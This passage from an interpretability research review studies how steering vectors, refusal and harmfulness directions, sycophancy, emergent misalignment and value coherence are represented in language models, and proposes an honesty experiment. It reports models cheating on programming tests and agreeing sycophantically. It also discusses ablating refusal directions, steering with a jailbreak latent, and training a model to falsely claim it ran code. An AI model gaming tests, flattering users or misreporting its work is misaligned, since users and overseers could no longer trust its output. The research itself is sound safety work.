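This multiplication is valid only if everything between the two features is linear. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers make it linear by freezing the attention patterns, the normalisation and the on-or-off state of each feature at their values on one prompt. People then have to group the features and work out what each group does. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to reduce this work.

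Freezing limits what a graph can show about steering. Suppose feature t turns on only when its input exceeds 3, and feature s supplies 2 on the chosen prompt. Feature t is off, so the graph contains no link between them, even though steering s up to 10 would turn t on. A graph of an ordinary run therefore misses any pathway that only strong steering activates, and a researcher would have to compare it with a graph of the steered run to find such pathways. Freezing attention patterns seems acceptable for refusal, given the small losses in Cheng and colleagues' test, but it would hide the effects of a direction that works mainly by changing attention.

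*CRaFT* (2026) uses attribution graphs to help choose which features to use for controlling refusal. The graphs' nodes are transcoder features and the scores of selected output words. The method can compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, or focus on prompts where the model is close to switching between refusing and complying. Graphs suit refusal because the first few words of a response often determine whether the model refuses. Tracing malice that develops over several paragraphs would require many graphs, and researchers would have to check that they describe the same mechanism.

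Emergent misalignment might be easier to study with a graph that shows only what training changed. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds such graphs for a base model and a version trained to reason. When the trained model was about to write "Wait" and reconsider, the largest contributions to that word came from new features that promote such words. These features seemed to rely mostly on what the base model already represented and less on other new features. The same analysis of a model trained on bad advice could show whether training created new mechanisms for malice or connected existing features to new outputs.

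### When steering takes a different route

A trace of a steered run shows how the steering signal travels, which may not be how the model normally produces the trait. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) compares these two pathways in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It looks separately for the earlier connections that produce the projection v·h and the later connections that carry the effect of steering.

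After researchers removed the refusal direction throughout the model, 699 of about 261,000 connections were enough to restore nearly 99% of the projection on that direction at layer 15. Disabling a larger set of 3,000 connections reduced the model's refusal score on harmful prompts from 4.9 to −9.7. When the researchers then restored only the projection on the refusal direction, a single number at each token, the score rose to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss.

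Apart from the projection onto the direction, later components apparently needed little of what the disabled connections supply. But the test favoured this result, because the researchers had chosen the connections for their effect on that projection. They also scored only the model's tendency to refuse, measured at the end of the prompt, so the result doesn't show that different kinds of refusal depend on the same variable.

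Sycophancy was different. Steering against a sycophancy vector at layer 20 cut the average sycophancy score from 80 to 39 out of 100, and about 3,000 connections, 4% of the candidates, carried almost all of this effect. To see how much the model uses this direction without steering, the researchers instructed it to be sycophantic in one run and not to be in another. They measured how far the instruction shifted its preference between a stored sycophantic answer and an ordinary one. They then copied parts of the layer-20 state from the second run into the first:

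| What they copied | Share of the shift removed |
|---|---|
| Only the projection on the sycophancy vector | 30% |
| Everything except that projection | 49% |
| The whole state | 81% |

So more of the instruction's effect passed through the rest of the state than through the direction, even though the direction steered the model well. The natural circuit was also much larger. A set of about 9,800 connections, selected by comparing the two instructions, preserved little of the sycophancy, and the researchers needed about 100,000 to bring the score close to normal. This is consistent with a trait that is scattered or has several dimensions. But the two instructions may differ in more than sycophancy, and some of the extra connections may carry those other differences.

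Shih and colleagues found a larger mismatch with function vectors, which are averages of certain attention heads' outputs that are used to make a model perform a task such as translating into Spanish. They used prompts with scrambled examples and added a vector to make the model perform the task anyway. The vector that worked was 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the change that correct examples caused at the same place. Shortening it to the length of that change cut its effect from 54% to under 1% of a reference effect in Qwen, and from 82% to under 2% in Llama. Copying in the state that correct examples produced at that one place also did almost nothing, so the model's usual signal probably lies partly in other tokens or later layers.

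Persona vectors are less extreme, because their usual doses are only small multiples of the natural difference in activity. But a strong dose could activate downstream components that the model doesn't otherwise use, much as stimulating a fly's forward-walking neurons activated cells that stay silent when it walks spontaneously. Repeating the trace at doses the model reaches without steering would show whether the same components respond.

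### Recognising harm and refusing

Language models seem to represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse that it leads to. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 chat models, whose chat formats put a few fixed formatting tokens between the user's request and the answer. They recorded the model's internal state at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token.

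At the end of the request, the states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful request or wrongly refused a harmless one. At the last formatting token, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. Leaving out the formatting tokens reduced refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, with smaller drops in the other two models.

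Averaging at the two positions gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, whose cosine similarity was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it unchanged.

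The harmfulness result is good evidence, because a vector that only promoted refusal language would have made "No" more likely. The refusal result is weaker evidence, because "No" is itself a refusal word, and the vector could have made it more likely even if it had also changed the model's judgement. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would avoid this problem.

Harm recognition probably feeds into refusal. It appears at an earlier token than refusal does, and adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless requests, though the effect was much weaker in Llama 2 and Qwen 2. We could test this directly by adding the harmfulness direction while holding the projection on the refusal direction at its unsteered value. If the model then stopped refusing harmless requests, harm recognition would be acting through the refusal direction. The harmfulness directions also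 varied more between categories of risk than the refusal directions did, as we would expect if several ways of detecting harm fed into a single refusal mechanism.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept such requests, but their internal measure of harmfulness hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues report a similar result for the refusal representation. Together, these results suggest that the training acted on something further downstream.

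A malice direction could be a similar switch. The model may already represent which advice would hurt someone, and the direction may only affect whether it gives that advice. Ablating the direction would then make the model safer without changing how it represents harm.

### Heads that write a persona vector

Researchers can also trace a direction back to the components that write it. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) built vectors for six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour, before and after each part of every layer. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the vector in the residual stream changed direction sharply at one attention layer and then stayed nearly constant. For every trait, the same three heads in that layer contributed most to the change. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads.

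They then asked Qwen to show each trait and set the outputs of these heads, along with similar heads in two other layers, to zero. The trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and general knowledge stayed about the same. Disabling random heads did not have this effect. Adding the vector only at the three heads usually balanced trait and coherence better than adding it to the whole residual stream.

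These heads write the persona vector, but locating them does not show which components read it. The experiments used system prompts to produce the traits, so the heads may carry forward whatever manner the prompt specifies. That would explain why the same heads are involved in both evil and humour. They may have no role in malice that comes from fine-tuning. Similar heads appeared in several layers of two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3.

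*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* looked for the heads that write a misalignment direction after fine-tuning. It compared three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. For each copy, the researchers ranked heads by how much they moved the state at layer 23 towards the copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model:

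| Training subject | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Transplanting the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another reproduced between 59% and 119% of their original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. Different kinds of bad advice therefore seem to strengthen some of the same writers. The evidence is limited to one small model, a single training run per subject, nine test prompts and one overall misalignment score. Each misbehaviour could also have separate readers even if the writers are shared.

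Researchers have traced very little of how a misaligned-persona direction affects later components of the model. Wang and colleagues steered with the toxic-persona latent and recorded its activity, and Danilov and colleagues studied their role-play latents in much the same way. These methods show how a latent changes the model's answers and when it is active, but not which components respond to it.

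Cheng and colleagues' method could be applied first to the jailbreak latent that Vetter and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B, since the model and its autoencoder are public. A researcher would steer with the latent and separately trace the connections behind two misbehaviours, such as recommending crimes and praising the domination of humans. If blocking the connections for one also stopped the other, the two would share a route. To test whether the latent acts as a gate, the researcher could ask the unsteered model how Ponzi schemes work and record which features produce the answer. If the same features became active when the steered model recommended a Ponzi scheme, the latent would be changing how the model uses knowledge it already has.

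## Evidence that trained values are unified or scattered

Developers who train models to be honest need to know whether the training produces a single disposition, which should carry over to situations they never tested, or a set of habits, which might not.

Honesty includes correcting a user's false claim, admitting ignorance, reporting that a test failed and declining to invent a source. Suppose a researcher scores each of these behaviours separately. Honesty is unified in a model if one internal variable s accounts for all of them, so that whenever s changes,

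change in behaviour i ≈ kᵢ × (change in s)

where kᵢ is a fixed number for each behaviour. Honesty is scattered if each behaviour can change substantially through its own mechanism while the others stay where they were. A value can also fall in between, as refusal seems to.

Much of the behavioural evidence concerns consistency, but consistent answers are only weak evidence for a unified value. A model that had memorised the opinions of one consistent author would answer consistently even if no single variable controlled its answers. It is also possible for a model to have one honesty variable and still be inconsistent, if the wording of a question changed how strongly each behaviour responds to that variable.

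### The dispute over coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the best-known case that models have coherent values. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The prompt allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, and the researchers varied the order of the options. They gave each outcome x a utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), fitted so that

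P(model prefers x to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If x has a mean utility of 1, y has 0 and both variances are ½, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

One set of utilities can fit a model's choices well only if those choices are consistent. A model that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has a cyclic preference that no utilities can represent. The three pairwise choices among x, y and z have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

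The utilities also implied disturbing trade-offs. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N units of each good, such as lives saved in one country, and calculated how much of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. By this measure, roughly ten American lives had the same utility for GPT-4o as one Japanese life.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced this ranking. When they had GPT-4o compare lives in the same countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. When they used a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose "no preference" for every pair. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that between 48.2% and 100% of answers were neutral across 24 models when the models were asked for their preferences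 directly and could answer "equal preference" or "depends".

The ranking could still be meaningful despite the neutral answers, because developers may have trained GPT-4o to say that all lives matter equally. Mazeika and colleagues had already pointed out that the model might deny its preferences if asked directly. A better test is whether the ranking predicts any of the model's behavior outside the questionnaire.

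Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran such a test on seven models. They first replicated the earlier result, with fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Language models that judged the entries without seeing the outcomes preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, a rate indistinguishable from chance.

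Entries written after an appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the method could detect differences in quality. Consequences mattered in one case, when winning would fund something plainly harmful. Those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor. This response to the fictional sponsor makes it less likely that the models ignored the favoured outcomes because they didn't believe in the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals followed their measured preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed. A ranking of outcomes seems to govern some behaviours that involve choosing or advising, but not how hard a model works.

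### How coherence fails

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a stricter test of models' choices. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 fixed statements. A model passes the test for a given ladder and statement if the outcome's win rate against the statement never falls as the outcome improves.

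On average, only 59.5% of these curves passed, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 model configurations. Models picked the better of two versions from the same ladder 97.3% of the time when comparing them directly, but their choices between these versions and other statements did not reliably reflect which version was better.

The pass rate makes the models look more erratic than they were, because a curve fails if it dips at any of its six steps. If dips occurred independently, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean a dip at only about 8% of steps. The test is also too lenient, because a flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its average curve was nearly flat, and it had the smallest share of curves with a statistically reliable trend (58%). A model can therefore score well because the improvements don't affect its choices.

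Coherence also varied with the subject. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text, where people argue more about religion than about saving lives. If so, some values could be unified in a model and others scattered.

Changing the task a model is working on also changes its preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same choices in five settings: a bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. Across more than 1.2 million choices, the ranking of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

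The two findings are compatible because exchange rates magnify small changes in utility. If two goods have curves with the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), so raising one curve by 0.9a multiplies the rate by about 2.5. When a is small, that shift may not change how very different outcomes rank. So the claim that GPT-4o values one life at ten times another is much less secure than the claim that it has a broad ranking of outcomes.

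Some of the shifts were systematic. On questions about which countries have better vibes or cooler people, all five models leaned further towards poorer countries, the "Global South", when writing the video script than they did on average across settings. Random inconsistency would not push five models the same way. One explanation is that the setting determines which character a model plays, and a video blogger has different tastes from an encyclopedia writer. Values could then be coherent within each character but differ between characters. The models may also have copied the opinions common in each kind of text.

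Internal recordings avoid the problem of answer formats. Gilg and colleagues fitted a preference direction to a model's choices about 13 topics and used it to predict utilities for tasks on a fourteenth. The predictions correlated with measured utilities at 0.83 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.87 in Qwen 3.5 122B, not far below the 0.87 and 0.94 reached when the fitting included every topic. When they added a line such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt, changes in the direction's scores for tasks about cheese closely matched changes in the model's choices (a correlation of about 0.95). If the model evaluated each topic separately, a direction fitted to some topics would be unlikely to predict the others this well.

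These results favour a shared measure of how attractive an option is, although Gilg and colleagues found several perpendicular directions that also track preferences, and removing their direction left choices almost unchanged. Such a measure would not make honesty unified, because a model could compare all its options on one scale and still have learned separately, in each kind of situation, how highly to rate an honest answer.

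### Splitting sycophancy

Studies of sycophancy test more directly whether a particular trait is unified. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separated three behaviours using sums and simple facts that the models could already answer correctly. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's wrong answer, such as 18 − 12 = 5. In genuine agreement, the answer it repeats is right. Sycophantic praise is flattery such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the user is right.

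One study built a mean-difference direction for each of three behaviours, two kinds of agreement and praise. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine similarity between the two agreement directions fell from about 0.99 in the early layers to about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed the more affected of the other two behaviours by 1.0 point. Adding the praise direction changed praise by 9.3 points and the more affected of the other two by 0.4.

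This separates praise from agreement fairly well, because praise and sycophantic agreement were both rare enough that their rates could have risen together, and they did not. It is weaker evidence that genuine and sycophantic agreement are separate. Before steering, the model agreed with every correct claim and almost no false ones. If it had a single variable for agreeing with the user, raising that variable would increase sycophantic agreement and leave genuine agreement at its maximum. Lowering it, as the researchers would have done by subtracting the genuine-agreement direction, would reduce genuine agreement and leave sycophantic agreement near zero. Each intervention would therefore appear to affect only one kind of agreement, even though the same variable controlled both.

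The perpendicular directions have a similar explanation. Suppose a state has two numbers, the first being 1 if the model agrees and −1 if it disagrees, and the second being 1 if the user's claim is true and −1 if it is false. Sycophantic agreement is then the state (1, −1) and genuine agreement is (1, 1). If the four combinations are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three gives

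- (1, −1) − (−⅓, ⅓) = (4/3, −4/3) for sycophantic agreement
- (1, 1) − (−⅓, −⅓) = (4/3, 4/3) for genuine agreement

These directions are perpendicular, even though the model uses one agreement variable for both behaviours. In an early layer, before the model has computed whether the claim is true, the second number would be missing and the two directions would be identical. This simple network would produce the fall in similarity from 0.99 to 0.07.

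A harder set of questions, on which the model agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time before steering, gives better evidence. The sycophantic-agreement direction affected sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as the next most affected behaviour. For the genuine-agreement direction and genuine agreement, the ratio was 2.9. A single agreement variable could not produce both results, because changing it would always affect the same kind of agreement more. Something else must distinguish the two kinds, and the model's judgement of whether the claim is true is an obvious candidate.

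Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as a whole because a mean-difference vector computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour, as in the scattered network. They acknowledge that they lacked a natural test of praise and did not study other sycophantic behaviours, such as emotional validation.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divided agreement differently, into factual and opinion sycophancy. In factual sycophancy, a model corrects a false claim and then gives in when the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, it starts neutral and then adopts the user's opinion. They borrowed double dissociation from cognitive science, where two abilities count as separate if each can fail while the other survives. They fitted probes and steering vectors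 on one kind of sycophancy and tested them on the other.

| Measurement | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| AUROC on factual sycophancy, own probe / other probe | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.70 |
| AUROC on opinion sycophancy, own probe / other probe | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.92 / 0.61 |
| Range of factual sycophancy under steering, own vector / other vector | About equal | 22 / 11 points |
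| Range of opinion sycophancy under steering, own vector / other vector | About equal | 59 / 19 points |

Sycophancy seems to be nearly unified in Gemma and mostly separate in Llama, so a result from one model may not hold in another. Vector similarity is the weakest part of this evidence, since dissimilar vectors can act through the same variable. The steering results are stronger evidence, because each kind of sycophancy in Llama changed at least twice as much under its own vector as under the other kind's vector. But the Llama vector for factual sycophancy had a weak effect even on its own behaviour, and Baez and colleagues warn that the datasets may differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy.

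They also reduced sycophancy in Llama further with two vectors than with one combined vector, to 7% instead of 14% for opinions and 9% instead of 11% for facts. Some improvement would be likely even if both vectors acted on the same mechanism, because adjusting the strength of each vector separately gives a researcher more settings to choose from.

### Spillover from training

Another way to look for a unified value is to train one of its behaviours and see whether the others change. Such spillover does happen. Models trained on bad advice about cars recommended robbing banks. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data, and report that this reduced the model's political bias, including in new scenarios.

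Spillover can also be partial. A GPT-4o model that learned to cheat on programming tests, for example, picked up some other misbehaviours without becoming broadly misaligned.

A unified value would explain spillover, because training that lowers the variable behind one dishonest behaviour would lower it for all of them. A change of persona would also explain it, because training a model to lie about one thing may make it more likely to speak as a dishonest character.

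In the third explanation, the behaviours share a cause in training, but no variable in the network represents the trait. In the scattered network, each of four behaviours depends on its own number. If an earlier component writes to all four numbers in the proportions (1, ½, ½, ½), training that strengthens this component until behaviour 1 rises by 4 also raises each of the others by 2. The training examples may also contain several behaviours at once. Bad medical answers often sound overconfident, for example, so a model that learns to give them learns overconfidence directly.

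Ordinary training creates the same difficulty on a larger scale. If developers reward honest answers about science, code and personal advice in the same month, all three will improve together from one model version to the next, and the correlation will come from the developers' schedule.

These explanations lead to different predictions. A change of persona should also alter traits unrelated to the trained behaviour, such as formality or humour. A unified value should produce changes in the same proportions, kᵢ, whichever behaviour the researcher trains. If the behaviours share a component, the pattern of changes should depend on which component the training changed.

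A lack of spillover is also ambiguous, because training might leave an honesty variable untouched and add an exception after it, so that the model lies in only one situation. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, the models' internal measure of harmfulness hardly changed. Researchers therefore have to measure the variable as well as the behaviours.

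### What each reading predicts

The four readings of a successful steering result predict different outcomes on seven tests. The table gives the predictions for a pure case of each reading.

| Test | Unified trait | Gate or persona switch | Scattered trait | Artificial push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | All the trait's behaviours rise in fixed proportions | A whole character appears, including habits outside the trait | Behaviours rise by unequal amounts, depending on their overlap with the vector | The trait rises, but mainly at doses the model never reaches by itself |
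| Removal | All the behaviours fall together | All the behaviours disappear, but their content remains stored | Some behaviours survive | Usually little change |
| Dose-response | Smooth curves that scale together | A jump on each prompt, at a threshold | Separate curves for separate behaviours | Flat within the natural range, then a rise |
| Tracking of unprompted behaviour | The projection predicts how strong each behaviour is | The projection predicts whether the behaviours appear, but not their strength | The projection predicts the average better than any one behaviour | The projection predicts nothing, or tracks the trait without causing it |
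| Other directions | They act through the same later variable | They open the same gate | They move different subsets of the behaviours | Many unrelated vectors work equally well |
| Change of persona | The same behaviours rise in every character | The current character gives way to another, or commits more fully to its role | Effects vary by behaviour and character | No stable pattern |
| Editing one behaviour | The others change in the same fixed proportions | The others change, along with unrelated traits | The others stay put unless they share a cause in training | Changes bear no relation to the direction |

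Addition and dose-response tests are hard to interpret at high doses, where every behaviour can reach its limit. Bas and Novak found that trait scores rose, peaked and then fell as the dose increased, while coherence fell throughout, so only the rising part is evidence about the trait.

### An experiment on honesty

Editing one behaviour is the most informative of the seven tests if the researcher combines it with steering and recording. Honesty is a good subject because it covers many concrete behaviours that are easy to score. The researcher would use three to find the direction: correcting a false claim, admitting ignorance and reporting a failed test. Ten others would play no part in finding it:

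1. admitting an earlier mistake
2. declining to invent a citation
3. criticising a weak essay
4. including unwelcome results in a summary
5. stating the uncertainty of a forecast
6. admitting that it has not run some code
7. mentioning a product's defects
8. admitting to being an AI
9. giving the true reason for a refusal
10. reporting how much of a task remains unfinished

The prompts should put the model under enough pressure that it is honest about 60% of the time, so that the rate of each behaviour can rise or fall. With 400 answers per behaviour, the standard error of each rate is about 2.4 percentage points. Judges should score each behaviour against its own concrete rule, without knowing which version of the model wrote the answer.

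The direction v would be the average activity on honest answers minus the average on dishonest ones, scaled to length one. The honest answer should agree with the user in half the examples and disagree in the rest, so that v does not simply measure agreement. The researcher should collect many examples, because Bas and Novak found that vectors from small sets peaked at lower doses than vectors from larger ones. One unit of v can then mean the average gap between the projections of honest and dishonest answers onto v in the original model.

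The researcher would next add half a unit of v, which stays within the model's natural range, and measure kᵢ, the change per unit, for each of the ten behaviours. They would repeat this while the model plays a con man, to see whether it becomes honest within the role or drops the role.

Then comes the retraining. The researcher would fine-tune five copies of the model, with different random seeds, to claim falsely that they have run code (behaviour 6), stopping when the honest rate falls from 60% to 20%. For each of the nine remaining behaviours, the unified reading predicts

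change in behaviour i = kᵢ × (change in projection on v)

Suppose kᵢ is 40 points per unit for criticising essays and 20 for stating uncertainty. If the projection falls by half a unit, the two rates should fall by 20 and 10 points. Finally, the researcher would reset the projection in the retrained copies to its original value and score the nine behaviours again.

Four sets of controls would rule out other explanations:

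- Copies trained on the same questions with honest answers would show what learning the subject does by itself.
- Copies trained on the same false claims, but after a request to pretend, would show whether the spillover depends on what the lie implies about the speaker.
- Copies trained to drop an unrelated habit, such as using bullet points, would show how much any fine-tuning disturbs honesty.
- Random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels, at the same dose as v, would show how much any push does.

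The numbers below are invented to illustrate what each reading might produce. Unless a row gives another unit, they are changes in percentage points from a starting rate of 60%, averaged over the relevant behaviours.

| Measurement (invented numbers) | Unified trait | Gate or persona switch | Scattered trait | Artificial push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten behaviours, adding half a unit (range) | +20 (17 to 23) | +20 (17 to 23) | +8 (0 to 30) | +1 (−2 to 3) |
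| Ten behaviours, adding four units | +39 | +39 | +25 | +30 |
| Projection after retraining, in units | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Nine other behaviours, predicted from kᵢ | −40 | −40 | −8 | 0 |
| Nine other behaviours, observed | −38 | −38 | −1 | −15 |
| Nine other behaviours after resetting the projection | +2 | +2 | +7 | −15 |
| Change in unrelated traits, on a 100-point scale | 1 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
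| Steered con man stays in role | 90% | 30% | 90% | 90% |

The dose matters because all the interpretations predict similar results at four units. The scattered trait can be identified after retraining, because the projection falls but the other nine behaviours hardly change. Resetting the projection then pushes those behaviours above their starting level, since they had barely fallen. The unified trait and the persona switch differ only in the last two rows, so an experiment that scored only honesty could not distinguish them.

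In the last column, scores for the nine behaviours fall by 15 points although the projection on v has not changed. The vector can make the model more honest, but something other than a change along v caused the spillover. Honesty might still be unified around a variable the researcher has not found, and the next step would be to look for what changed inside the retrained copies.

The table omits the case where behaviour 6 collapses while the projection and the other nine behaviours stay the same. This could mean that honesty is scattered or that training added an exception for claims about running code. Adding half a unit of v to the retrained copies would help to decide between these explanations. If the other nine behaviours still rose by about 20 points each, they would probably still share a variable, and training would have disconnected only behaviour 6 from it. Repeating the procedure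 with a different behaviour retrained would show whether behaviour 6 was a special case.
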